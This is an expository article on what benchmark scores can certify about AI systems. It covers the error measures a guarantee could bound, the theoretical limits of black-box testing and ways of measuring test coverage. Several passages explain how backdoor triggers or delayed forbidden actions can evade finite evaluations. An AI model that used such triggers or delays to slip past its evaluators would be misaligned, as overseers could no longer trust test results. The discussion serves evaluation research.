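# Worst-case and domain-wide error guarantees for AI benchmark evaluations

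## What a benchmark score says and which error a guarantee could bound

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called test items, with a rule for marking the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure and compare AI systems. A grader, which may be a person, a program or another model, assigns the system's output on each item a loss of 0 if it is correct, 1 if it is wrong, or sometimes a value in between. The benchmark score is usually the accuracy, the share of items the system got right.

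An error guarantee puts an upper limit on a system's error over a whole input domain, the full set of inputs the guarantee covers. Most of those inputs have never been tested. A certificate consists of this limit, its assumptions and its confidence level.

The confidence level comes from sampling. A tester who draws 100 items at random and sees 90 right answers has an estimate of 90 per cent, but another draw could have given a different figure. So the tester also computes a range called a confidence interval. If the sampling were repeated many times, intervals computed this way would contain the true value a stated share of the time. That share is the confidence level, commonly 95 per cent. The textbook formula for a 95 per cent interval, which *Beyond the Singular* (2025) applies to language-model benchmarks, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of its estimated variance.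 For 90 right out of 100, it gives roughly 84 to 96 per cent. Repeating the sampling could mean asking the same questions again or drawing new ones, and the two readings give different intervals.

### The addition example

A system that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 9999 has a domain of 10,000 × 10,000 = 10<sup>8</sup> ordered pairs, counting 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 separately. Addition is a convenient example because the right answer is never in dispute and the domain is finite, yet far larger than any ordinary test set. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) use addition in the same way in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, a conference paper on the theory of evaluation. Each pair is a task, the grader compares the output with the true sum, and the capability being tested is correctness on every pair.

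Even here the loss depends on the grader. In the Google preprint *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested language models on addition and marked a response correct if any run of digits in it matched the sum. A response that gave the right sum and then replaced it with a wrong one would pass.

Their results also show that models' addition errors are unevenly distributed. They tested models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 random pairs of numbers at each length from 1 to 100 digits. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and two kinds of error accounted for 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's wrong answers and 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's. These errors were misaligning the two numbers before adding and mishandling a "close carry", a column that sums to exactly 9 or 10, where the decision to carry is borderline.

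Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe a starker case from earlier work by two of them. A one-layer network reached 99 per cent accuracy on addition but failed when a carry had to cascade through two or more digits. For example, it gave 901 for 555 + 446 instead of 1001.

### Six quantities, from weakest to strongest

Let $x$ be an input and $e(x)$ the expected loss on it, averaged over any randomness in the system. For an adder that always gives the same answer to the same question, $e(x)$ is either 0 or 1. The quantities a guarantee could bound are different ways of summarizing the 10<sup>8</sup> values of $e(x)$ in one number.

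The weakest is the error on the fixed items $x_1, \dots, x_m$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} e(x_i)$$

Accuracy is one minus this error rate. It measures performance only on those $m$ items, so a lookup table of their answers would score perfectly.

The failure rate reaches beyond the test set. It needs a target distribution $P$, which states the probability with which each input in the domain arises. The failure rate, also called the average error, is

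$$\mu_P = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}[e(x)]$$

If all pairs are equally likely, the failure rate is the share of the 10<sup>8</sup> sums that the adder gets wrong. The same adder can have a different failure rate under another $P$. For example, a shop adds many prices that end in 99, and those sums carry more often than random ones.

An average can hide a bad tail, which is why *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) turned from bounding expected loss to bounding quantiles of the loss. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) gives the definition:

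$$Q(\beta) = \inf\{l : F(l) \ge \beta\}$$

Here $F(l)$ is the share of cases with a loss of at most $l$, so $Q(0.95)$ is the smallest loss that at least 95 per cent of cases do not exceed. When each case is a single right-or-wrong answer, the quantile gives no information beyond the failure rate. For example, if 0.45 per cent of answers are wrong, $Q(0.99)$ is 0 and $Q(0.999)$ is 1. The quantile becomes informative when the cases are whole tasks, each with its own error rate, or when the loss is graded. A related measure is the average loss over the worst few per cent of cases. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) treats this average, the quantile and the mean as members of one family.

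Worst-group error drops the question of how common a bad case is. Given a stated family of subgroups or environments $g$, each with failure rate $\mu_g$, it is

$$\max_g \mu_g$$

Wu and colleagues call this "worst-case risk", an unlucky overlap in vocabulary, because inside each group it is still an average.

The number of failing inputs does without probabilities over the domain altogether:

$$C = |\{x : e(x) > 0\}|$$

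On a small enough domain, a tester can count the errors directly. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, found that the small model Gemma 2 2B gave wrong answers to 3,329 of 319,972 three-digit additions with sums under 1,000, or 1.04 per cent. Only 320,400 such pairs exist, so the test covered nearly all of them.

Last comes the worst-case error, the largest expected error on any single input:

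$$\max_x e(x)$$

The worst-case error of a deterministic adder is 0 if all 10<sup>8</sup> sums are right and 1 otherwise. Wu and colleagues prove that, without extra assumptions about the system, testing part of a domain cannot in general certify that the worst-case error is 0, or even certify a close estimate of the number of wrong answers.

This order is only approximate in places. A limit on the worst-case error also limits the average error under any target distribution. A limit on the number of failures limits the failure rate over the whole domain, but may not usefully limit it within a small group. For example, 100 failing pairs are one in a million over the whole domain, but they could make up an entire group of 100 pairs. A good quantile doesn't guarantee a good average, because it doesn't reflect how large the errors beyond its level are.

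### Equal accuracy, unequal errors

Suppose an adder called Cascade is a simplified version of the one-layer network. It fails on all pairs whose units digits sum to 10 or more while the tens digits and the hundreds digits each sum to 9, so that a carry has to run through two further columns, and on no others. Multiplying the number of possible digit pairs in each column (45 × 10 × 10 × 100) gives 450,000 failing inputs, or 0.45 per cent of the domain. A second adder, Scatter, also gets 450,000 pairs wrong, but they are spread across the domain in no pattern. Both have an accuracy of 99.55 per cent on uniformly random pairs, and either would get a perfect score on about 64 per cent of random 100-item tests.

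The column sums divide the domain into 18 tasks. The units digits sum to at most 9 or to at least 10, and the tens digits and the hundreds digits each sum to at most 8, exactly 9, or at least 10. Cascade fails one task completely and makes no errors on the other 17. Scatter has an error of about 0.45 per cent on each of the 18.

A third adder, Chance, makes errors at random. It follows the error model that Bie and colleagues propose for close carries. It makes an error at each close carry with probability $p$, independently of the others, so it gets a sum with $n$ close carries right with probability $(1-p)^n$. They report that this formula often fits the carry errors closely, though not for every model. Setting $p$ to 0.0059 gives Chance the same failure rate as the other two adders.

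| | Cascade | Scatter | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate, all pairs equally likely | 0.45% | 0.45% | 0.45% |
| 90% quantile of error over the 18 tasks | 0 | about 0.45% | about 1.4% |
| Worst-group error over the 18 tasks | 100% | about 0.45% | about 1.4% |
| Inputs with some chance of failure | 450,000 | 450,000 | 56,953,279 |
| Worst-case error | 100% | 100% | about 2.3% |

Which adder is best depends on the row. Cascade does best on the 90 per cent quantile because the one task it always fails is only an eighteenth of the list. At the 95 per cent level, its figure rises from 0 to 100 per cent. Anyone who reports a quantile therefore has to fix the level and the weight of each task before looking at the results.

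### Chance of failure and share of inputs that can fail

Chance can fail on more than half the domain, but its failure rate on any single input is at most about one in 43. Cascade fails on fewer than one input in 200, but it fails on those every time. So "wrong 1 per cent of the time" is ambiguous for a randomised system. It may mean that the system always fails on 1 per cent of inputs, or that it fails on every input with 1 per cent probability. If runs are independent, a majority vote over three of them cuts the error in the second case from 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent, but leaves it unchanged in the first.

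In the preprint *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, Ye (2026) treats each benchmark problem as having its own success probability, and distinguishes the average of these probabilities from the share of problems above some threshold. A moderate number of runs per problem can give a precise estimate of the share that a model solves at least half the time. The share it can ever solve is harder to estimate. A problem with no successes so far may still have a small chance of being solved, so the data give a useful lower bound but no useful upper bound. Likewise, an input that has survived 50 runs may fail on the next, so testing gives only a lower bound on the number of inputs that can fail.

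In another preprint, *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems from the exercise site LeetCode. On average, 79.7 per cent of problems were either passed in all five runs or failed in all five, which is closer to Cascade than to Chance. But the study used only one benchmark and a low randomness setting, and five runs are unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a thousand.

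### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report on the statistics of benchmark scores. The report distinguishes two measures that evaluators tend to conflate. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

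The point estimates come out much alike, but the uncertainty does not. If the benchmark itself is the target, a repetition would use the same questions, and the only noise is the model's inconsistency from run to run. If the questions stand in for a larger population, the luck of which ones got into the benchmark counts as well. Zhou and colleagues write out the two variances. With $N$ problems, $R$ runs of each, $\sigma_b^2$ for the spread of success probabilities between problems and $\mu_w$ for the average run-to-run variance within a problem, they are

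$$\text{fixed problems: } \frac{\mu_w}{NR} \qquad\qquad \text{new problems: } \frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

More runs shrink the $\mu_w$ term only. The spread between problems stays until someone writes more problems.

NIST evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. The charts in *New Report*, NIST's web summary of the work, compare intervals on one of these, GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The simplest method averages the scores over the questions and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. For benchmark accuracy, this gives much wider intervals than necessary. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals are valid but again the widest. Running each question several times narrows them. A generalized linear mixed model, a regression that estimates both the difficulty of each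 question and the models' abilities, narrows them further but requires more assumptions. Even so, the intervals are wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and some pairs of models differ significantly on the benchmark but not in the wider population of questions.

Zhou and colleagues measured the same contrast for their coding problems. Pooling all 495 runs of a model as if they were independent gave an interval about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed problems and about half as wide as it should be for new ones.

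Generalized accuracy is an improvement, but only one step up the list, because it is still an average. It is one minus the failure rate, with "questions similar to these" as the target distribution. A larger and better-analysed sample of addition problems would narrow the interval around Cascade's 99.55 per cent, but Cascade would still fail the same task. The population is also vague. Zhou and colleagues concede that their problems were the most recent ones on the site, not a random draw, which makes it an idealisation to apply the score to similar questions. Most benchmarks probably share that weakness.

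NIST's analysis includes an example of what the average leaves out. A set of models scored roughly 83 per cent on each of two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about reading simple tables and one about spotting invalid arguments. Results on the table task were steadier on each question but varied more from question to question than results on the logic task.

### Choosing the quantity

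An evaluator therefore has to decide which quantity the intended use requires before picking a statistical method. To rank two models on a published leaderboard, the evaluator needs only their accuracy on the fixed items. A firm that wants to budget for correcting wrong totals on next year's invoices needs the failure rate under a target distribution that resembles its invoices. If the firm sells its adder to 500 customers, each with a different mix of sums, and promises 95 per cent of them an error below some level, it needs a quantile of the error across customers. A public service that answers questions in twenty languages, and must not serve any of them much worse than the rest, needs the worst-group error.

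The number of failing inputs matters to an engineer who plans to patch the system, because a table of exceptions can hold 200 bad pairs but not 57 million. Worst-case error is the right target when a single wrong output can do damage that no number of correct outputs can offset, or when an attacker chooses the input. A failure rate of one in a million offers little protection against an attacker who has found a failing input and can send it repeatedly.

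## What finite black-box testing cannot certify

In a black-box evaluation, the tester chooses inputs and sees outputs but has no access to the system's code, weights or internal states. Most benchmarks work this way. A tester who has tested only part of the domain cannot rule out an error on the rest, because the observed answers would be the same whether or not that error existed.

### The untested input

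Suppose an adder has given the right sum on every pair in a test set, and at least one pair remains untested. A second adder could match the first on every tested pair but give a wrong sum on an untested one. The two adders would produce identical test records, so no analysis of those records could tell them apart. Wu and colleagues make the same argument for any unrestricted system.

Tests drawn at random have only a small chance of catching the error. If exactly one of the 10<sup>8</sup> pairs fails, and the tester draws $T$ different pairs, the bad pair is among them with probability $T/10^8$. A 95 per cent chance of finding it therefore requires 95 million tests, or 95 per cent of the domain. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer before the failure is correct and doesn't help locate the error. If the tester draws with replacement, so that pairs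 can repeat, the number of tests rises to about 300 million.

Larger numbers of failures are much easier to find:

| Failing pairs out of 10<sup>8</sup> | Random tests for a 95% chance of hitting one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95,000,000 |
| 100 | about 2,950,000 |
| 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 450,000 (Cascade) | 665 |

A test of ordinary size would soon reveal that Cascade, the adder that fails when a carry runs through two further columns, makes errors. But a feasible test cannot rule out a small number of failures, and how small depends on the size of the test.

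When a system runs over time, a test can also end before the failure occurs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a preprint on gatekeeping AI agents, gives simple programs that escape detection when a test limits the inputs tried or the steps observed. One program promptly returns 0 on every input except a single value $m$, on which it runs forever. For any finite set of test inputs, some $m$ lies outside the set. Another program counts down from a number $d$ and then performs a forbidden operation. If the tester observes only a fixed number of steps, a large enough $d$ delays that operation until after the test ends.

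### Earlier statements from software engineering

Software engineers have known this argument for more than half a century. Dijkstra illustrated it in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit had 2<sup>54</sup> possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years.

Dijkstra argued that such a multiplier must get every multiplication right, even though it will perform only a negligible fraction of them in its working life, because nobody knows in advance which ones its users will need. A feasible sample could also leave whole classes of critical cases untested. He concluded that testing can show "the presence of bugs" but never their absence, and that the only hope is to take the mechanism's structure into account rather than treat it as a black box.

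*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) showed that testing can be impractical even when the goal is a very low probability of failure rather than correctness on every input. Life-critical systems such as aircraft controls had to meet failure probability targets of around 10<sup>-7</sup> to 10<sup>-9</sup> for missions of one to ten hours. At 10<sup>-9</sup> per ten-hour mission, the mean time to failure is about 10<sup>10</sup> hours. The expected wait for the first failure is therefore 1.14 million years when testing one unit, or 114 years when testing 10,000 units at once.

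Those figures assume a system that takes ten inputs a second and a test that runs at the same speed. For a system that takes one input a day but that testers can run at a tenth of a second per input, Butler and Finelli's formula gives 1.32 years of testing. So the testing time depends on how many inputs the guarantee has to cover and how fast testers can try them. Butler and Finelli add that checking the answers can take longer than running the program, which is also true of many AI benchmarks.

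### The hidden interval

Theorem 3.10 of Wu and colleagues shows that black-box testing in general cannot establish even a guarantee weaker than zero errors, such as a count of the failing inputs that is right to within a thousand. The theorem holds even if the tester knows that the system is small, because a small system can still have odd exceptions.

Each input in the theorem is a string of $n$ bits, so the domain has $2^n$ inputs. The function $f(x)$ is 1 if the system fails on $x$ and 0 if it succeeds, and $C(f)$ is the number of failing inputs. A testing procedure makes at most $T$ queries and then outputs an estimate of $C(f)$. It may use randomness and may choose each query in the light of earlier answers. The procedure succeeds if, for every system in the class, its estimate is within $M$ of the true count with probability at least 2/3. Wu and colleagues prove that no procedure succeeds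 when

$$T(2M+1) \le 2^{n-2}$$

The class consists of Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates such as AND and OR. The theorem holds for all sufficiently large $n$ and allows the circuits at least $cn$ gates, for some constant $c$.

The proof begins with a fair coin toss. On heads, the procedure tests a system that never fails. On tails, it tests a system that fails on $2M+1$ consecutive inputs, starting at a random place, where the input bit strings are read as whole numbers. Wu and colleagues choose this length because no estimate can be within $M$ of both 0 and $2M+1$. If the procedure sees only correct answers, it can't distinguish the two cases, and any estimate it gives will be off by more than $M$ in at least one of them.

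We first consider a procedure that uses no randomness. As long as every answer is correct, it follows one predetermined list of at most $T$ queries. Each query lies in at most $2M+1$ of the possible runs, so a random run contains a query on the list with probability at most about $T(2M+1)/2^n$. The theorem's condition keeps this probability to at most a quarter. So on tails, the procedure misses the run at least three-quarters of the time and gets the same all-correct record as on heads.

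If the procedure's estimate on that record is $M$ or less, it is wrong whenever the coin lands tails and the queries miss the run, which happens with probability at least 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. If the estimate is above $M$, it is wrong whenever the coin lands heads, which happens with probability 1/2. Either way, the procedure fails with probability at least 3/8, more than the 1/3 that the definition of success allows.

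Randomness doesn't change this result. A randomised procedure is equivalent to choosing a deterministic procedure at random before testing begins. Each deterministic procedure fails at least 3/8 of the time on the mixture of systems above, so a random choice among them does too. Since this failure rate is an average over the systems, at least one system must make the randomised procedure fail at least 3/8 of the time. This last step is an application of Yao's minimax principle, a standard tool in the theory of computation.

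The bad system must also belong to the class. A circuit can check whether $x$ lies in a run that starts at $a$ using two comparisons, $x \ge a$ and $x \le a + 2M$, and an AND gate. Comparing $x$ with a fixed $n$-bit number takes a number of gates proportional to $n$, so the whole circuit is small. Wu and colleagues place the failures in a row because an arbitrary set of $2M+1$ failures might need a much larger circuit.

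With $n = 40$, the domain has about 1.1 trillion inputs, the number of ordered pairs of integers from 0 to 1,048,575. For $M = 1000$, the condition holds up to $2^{38}/2001$, or about 137 million queries. No method of choosing that many queries can reliably distinguish a perfect system from one with 2,001 failures. The theorem doesn't specify how large $n$ must be, but the counting argument works at $n = 40$.

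The same counting argument for numbers from 0 to 9999 shows that 12,000 tests are not enough to reliably count the wrong sums to within 1,000. The hard case is an adder that is wrong only when, say, the first number is 4217 and the second is from 3000 to 5000.

The theorem is compatible with ordinary estimates of accuracy. If the tolerance $M$ is 1 per cent of the domain, its condition covers only procedures with 12 queries or fewer, and a few thousand random tests can estimate the failure rate to within a percentage point. The theorem is restrictive when the tolerated number of failures is a tiny share of the domain, as it is when certifying correctness on every input.

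### Why a limit on size does not help

A few well-chosen tests cannot identify every system that has a short description. In the 40-bit example, the starting point of the interval takes only 40 bits to write down, and each test gives one bit of information, right or wrong. Forty tests would be enough if each answer eliminated half of the remaining candidates. But nearly every candidate gives the right answer on nearly every input, so a right answer eliminates at most 2,001 of about 1.1 trillion starting points. Wu and colleagues stress that their result holds even when the number of queries exceeds the length of the system's description.

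Tightening the size limit would not help much in the addition example. In the theorem, the correct answer is 0 on every input, so a perfect system needs almost no circuitry, but an adder needs gates for every digit. Confining errors to an interval takes two comparisons with fixed numbers, and the number of gates they need grows at the same rate as the adder's. A limit modestly above the size of a correct adder therefore also admits an adder with a hidden interval of errors. To exclude the faulty adder, the tester would have to know the size of the smallest correct adder and that the system under test is hardly bigger. A limit large enough to admit a language model with billions of parameters would be far too loose to exclude hidden errors of this kind.

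Wu and colleagues prove the theorem only for circuits, but they expect similar results for neural networks, including transformers, the design behind most current language models. The extension is plausible because a network can also compare numbers with thresholds. Restricting a system's form, unlike restricting its size alone, can sometimes make finite testing sufficient, as it does for parity functions.

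### Conditions that are rare in testing and common in use

Many evaluators care more about the failure rate in use than about the number of failing inputs. Estimates of that rate can be wrong because the test inputs may differ from the ones users send. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a February preprint (Srivastava, 2026), calculates how large this error can be. In one of its examples, developers test a self-driving car on data with little snow and then sell it to someone who drives only in a snowy region.

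Srivastava calls the inputs on which a system's behaviour changes triggers. Four symbols describe the problem:

- $m$ is the number of test inputs.
- $\varepsilon$ is the probability that a test input is a trigger.
- $\delta$ is the probability that an input in use is a trigger, and is larger than $\varepsilon$.
- $L$ is the difference between the expected loss on triggers and on other inputs.

A passive evaluator draws $m$ independent inputs from the test distribution. Consider a safe system and an unsafe one that behaves identically except on triggers. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ the test includes no trigger, and the evaluator sees the same results from both. Yet their failure rates in use differ by at least $\delta L$, so one estimate cannot be close to both. For at least one of the two systems, the expected absolute error of any estimate is at least

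$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

If $m\varepsilon$ is at most 1/6, this is at least $5\delta L/24$.

Cascade, for example, is always wrong on its triggers and always right elsewhere, so $L = 1$. Triggers make up 0.45 per cent of uniformly random pairs, so $\varepsilon = 0.0045$. An accounts office might use Cascade to check that the two parts of a budget add up to a round thousand, as in 6375 + 3625. Every such sum is a trigger unless both numbers end in 0. If triggers make up a fifth of the office's sums, $\delta = 0.2$.

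For a test of 100 random pairs, the bound is 0.2/4 × 0.637, or about 0.032. However the evaluator predicts the office's failure rate from the test, the prediction will be off by at least about 3.2 percentage points on average for at least one of Cascade and a perfect adder. With 1,000 random pairs, the bound falls to about 0.05 percentage points, because a test of that size almost always includes a trigger.

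The passive bound is severe only when the test is small or the triggers are very rare. For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, Srivastava calculates that an evaluator needs 1,000 draws on average to find the first trigger, 2,996 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance. Finding a trigger reveals the fault but not how often users will run into it, because the test inputs carry no information about $\delta$.

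An adaptive evaluator may choose any input and use earlier answers to decide what to try next. To defeat this strategy, Srivastava scatters the triggers with a random hash function, so that every new query has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of hitting one, wherever the evaluator looks. The expected error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-m\varepsilon)$$

for at least one system in the class, which comes to $7\varepsilon L/32$ or more if $m\varepsilon$ is at most 1/8.

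This result is much weaker than the passive bound because $\varepsilon$ replaces $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $L = 1$ and 100 queries, it guarantees an error of only about 0.02 percentage points. Srivastava explains that evenly scattered triggers are on average just as rare in use as in testing, so the construction cannot produce a system that fails on a fifth of real inputs while evading a tester who can search anywhere. Such a system requires triggers that users can produce but testers cannot find. Under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, Srivastava proves that a system can be unsafe on every input in use, yet no tester with realistic computing power can distinguish it from a safe one by queries alone.

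### Whether trained systems resemble the worst case

These theorems show that each testing procedure fails on some system in a class, but they give no reason to believe that a particular trained model is such a system. Srivastava notes in the preprint's limitations that its bounds come from worst-case constructions and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way.

An evaluator can therefore reply that nobody chose the network to fool the test. Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors on examples, and nothing in that process would obviously place 2,001 failures on inputs that no tester will try.

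The reply is reasonable, but it needs a premise about what training produces. In the proof of Theorem 3.10, the system with the hidden interval has a prior probability of one half. At the limit of the condition, by Bayes' rule, its probability after an all-correct record is still 3/7, or about 43 per cent. With a prior of one in a million, the same record would lower the probability to about 0.75 in a million. The tester could then trust the system, but nearly all of that trust would have been justified before testing. So anyone who makes this reply has to show, with evidence from outside the test record, that failures of the kind the test would miss are improbable.

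One candidate for the premise is that neural networks favour simple functions. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) defend a version of it against a different family of worst-case results, the no free lunch theorems, which imply that all learning methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. They argue that almost all of those problems are patternless, while real ones tend to have low Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that a short program can generate the data. They argue that neural networks also favour low complexity, and in their experiments even untrained language models with random weights favoured low-complexity sequences.

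A preference for simplicity would count heavily against Scatter, the adder whose 450,000 errors follow no pattern, because listing those errors takes about 4 million bits. It would count much less against Cascade, whose errors can be described in one sentence, or against the hidden interval, which is specified by just a starting point and a length.

Suppose each extra bit of description halves a system's prior probability. In the 40-bit domain, specifying where an interval starts takes 40 bits, which makes an exception on any given interval very unlikely. But there are about 2<sup>40</sup> possible starting points, so the two factors cancel when the probabilities are added up. The probability that some interval is an exception then depends on how many bits it takes to describe this kind of exception at all, and nobody has measured that for trained networks well enough to determine how likely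 such exceptions are.

Software testing has its own version of the premise, the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that most programmers write correct or almost correct code. It underlies mutation testing, in which testers make small changes to a program and check whether their test suite detects them. A suite that detects these changes should also detect real bugs, if real bugs resemble them. Stein, Herbold and colleagues tried to recreate real bugs through chains of such changes in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* (2021). They found that the hypothesis seems to hold, but that mutation testing lacks important kinds of change needed to produce representative bugs.

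The hypothesis does not transfer easily to trained models. *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021) points out that the "programmer" of a model's behaviour is in effect the training framework, whose mistakes need not resemble a person's. Testers also cannot tell how close a trained model already is to the behaviour they want. Even for ordinary software, "almost correct" describes the code, not how many inputs it fails on. An adder with one superfluous exception is almost correct in this sense, and random tests miss this kind of fault.

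Training can produce simple regions of failure without an adversary. The one-layer network on which Cascade is based failed on a compact, easily described class of sums, though nobody had designed it to. But Cascade's failures are common enough to show up within several hundred random tests, so the example doesn't show that training also produces failures too rare to find. Black-box testers can't easily determine how often training produces such tiny regions of failure, because they can report only failures in regions large enough for their tests to hit.

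The assumption that nobody chose the system to fool the tester is weakest where someone has influenced which failures remain. Srivastava cites research on backdoors, in which an attacker trains a model to misbehave on a chosen trigger. The attacker can pick a trigger that standard tests leave out, which makes the assumption false. Developers can also weaken the assumption without malice. If they repeatedly adjust a model until it passes a published test set, they remove the failures on those items but may leave others, so a perfect score on the same items is poor evidence about the rest of the domain.

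## Defining the input domain and measuring test coverage

The domain of the addition example is all ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9999. Anyone can list the pairs, check whether a given input is among them and calculate how far apart two inputs are, but none of this is possible for free text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10<sup>94</sup> sequences of just 20 tokens, and a prompt can be far longer. Nearly all of these are gibberish, and there is no agreed list of the ones that count as questions.

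Text also has no natural measure of distance between inputs. The number of changed letters is a poor guide to whether a model's answer will change. *Antidote or Placebo?* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" left its answer unchanged, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" reversed it. Difficulty for people is also a poor guide to which inputs a model will get wrong. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (Nguyen, 2026) notes that AI systems can solve research-level mathematics problems and yet assert that 9.11 is greater than 9.9.

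An evaluator can define the input domain by writing a rule for which inputs are eligible. In the July preprint *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) describes an imaginary Ontario law firm that wants an AI system to draft research memos. A request is eligible if it is in English, concerns Ontario law, gives the relevant dates and employment facts, and asks either whether a termination clause is enforceable or how much notice is reasonable. A lawyer can apply this rule to any new request, although nobody could list all the eligible ones.

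A rule like this settles what is in the domain but not how much of it a test set represents. To measure that, the evaluator has to replace the domain with something countable. Most measures of test coverage have the form

$$\text{coverage}(S) = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \varphi(u, S)$$

where $S$ is the test set, $U$ is a list of units, and $\varphi(u,S)$ is 1 if the tests cover unit $u$ and 0 if they don't. Ren and colleagues use a version of this formula for the neurons of a network, but the units can also be topics, combinations of settings or sentences in a specification. A coverage of 100 per cent means little until one knows what the units are.

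### Partitions and taxonomies

A partition divides the domain into non-overlapping cells, and coverage is the share of cells that contain at least one test. Taxonomies, such as a list of school subjects and their topics, are partitions that people draw up by hand.

The 18 addition tasks partition the input pairs by what their units, tens and hundreds digits sum to. One test per task gives full coverage and is certain to expose Cascade, the adder that fails every sum in one of the tasks, whereas random testing needs 665 pairs for a 95 per cent chance. But this partition does so well because whoever drew it already knew that carries cause trouble. Dividing the pairs by the number of digits in each number would instead give 16 cells. One random test in each cell would again be full coverage, but would expose Cascade only about 5 per cent of the time. Even the 18 well-chosen tests expose Scatter,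 whose errors follow no pattern, only about 8 per cent of the time.

A test set can cover every cell of a partition and still miss differences within a cell. Topic labels on benchmarks do capture some real differences. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues, 2026) cites a breakdown of results on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, in which the overall score was 54 per cent but scores by topic ranged from 27 to 74 per cent. A test set that left out the weak topics would have missed many failures. The breakdown doesn't show whether the failures within a weak topic are spread evenly or concentrated in a part of it that the label doesn't describe.

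### Combinations of factors

Software testers often describe an input by a handful of factors, each with a few possible values. Combinatorial coverage, also called t-way coverage, takes every choice of $t$ factors and counts the combinations of their values. With $k$ factors of $v$ values each, the number of units is

$$\binom{k}{t}v^t$$

and coverage is the share of them that appear in at least one test.

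Suppose a tester asks a language model for sums and varies three things: how the numbers are written, the language of the question, and whether the model should show its working. Four tests cover every pair of values:

| Test | Numbers | Language | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | digits | English | sum only |
| 2 | digits | French | with working |
| 3 | words | English | with working |
| 4 | words | French | sum only |

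There are three pairs of factors, each with four combinations of values, which makes 12 units. Each test covers three of them, and the four tests cover all 12 with no repeats. Trying every full combination would take eight tests. The reduction grows quickly with the number of factors. For ten two-valued factors, six tests can cover all 180 pairs, compared with 1,024 tests to try every full combination.

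If a system fails whenever particular values of at most $t$ of the listed factors occur together, full t-way coverage is certain to trigger the failure. It can miss failures that need more factors. For example, a model that goes wrong only when the numbers are in words, the question is in French and the answer must include working would pass all four tests above. Cascade is also a three-way fault, since it depends on the units, tens and hundreds columns together. Nine tests can cover every pair of column conditions and still leave out the one triple that causes the failure.

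The method's reliability therefore depends on the list of factors and on the guess about how many of them a failure involves. For ordinary software with a dozen configuration settings, testers can base that guess on past bugs. For free text, they have to invent the factors first, and the count leaves out any failure that depends on a factor they didn't think of.

### Distance and the cost of dimension

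Another approach places every input at a point in space and asks how far the untested points are from the tested ones. For text, this requires an embedding, a function that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings tend to land close together. Given a distance $d$ on the domain $X$, the covering radius of a test set $S$ is

$$\rho(S) = \sup_{x \in X}\,\min_{s \in S}\, d(x,s)$$

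The covering radius is the largest distance from any input to its nearest test. The covering number $N(\varepsilon)$ is the fewest points needed to bring the covering radius down to $\varepsilon$.

Covering numbers rise steeply with dimension. Take the unit cube, in which every coordinate runs from 0 to 1, and let the distance between two points be the largest difference in any one coordinate (the sup norm). A test with radius 0.1 then covers a small cube with sides of 0.2, whose volume in $D$ dimensions is $0.2^D$. The whole cube has volume 1, so the tester needs at least

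$$\left(\frac{1}{0.2}\right)^D = 5^D$$

points, and a regular grid achieves this number. That is 25 points in two dimensions, 3,125 in five and 9,765,625 in ten. In 100 dimensions it is about 8 × 10<sup>69</sup>, and text embeddings often have hundreds.

If real texts occupy only a small part of the embedding space, as they may, far fewer test points would be enough to cover them. This is hard to check because nobody can list all real texts. In practice, a tester takes a pool of sample texts and measures the distance from each one to its nearest test. The largest of these distances is only a lower bound on the covering radius, since a text outside the pool may lie further from every test.

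Even a small covering radius limits error only if error changes little over short distances. Suppose a tester runs a million tests, one for every pair of multiples of 10 in the addition domain. No pair in the domain differs from its nearest tested pair by more than 9 in either number. Cascade passes every test, because numbers that end in 0 never produce a carry from the units column. Inputs that are close in value can still differ in the property that makes the adder fail.

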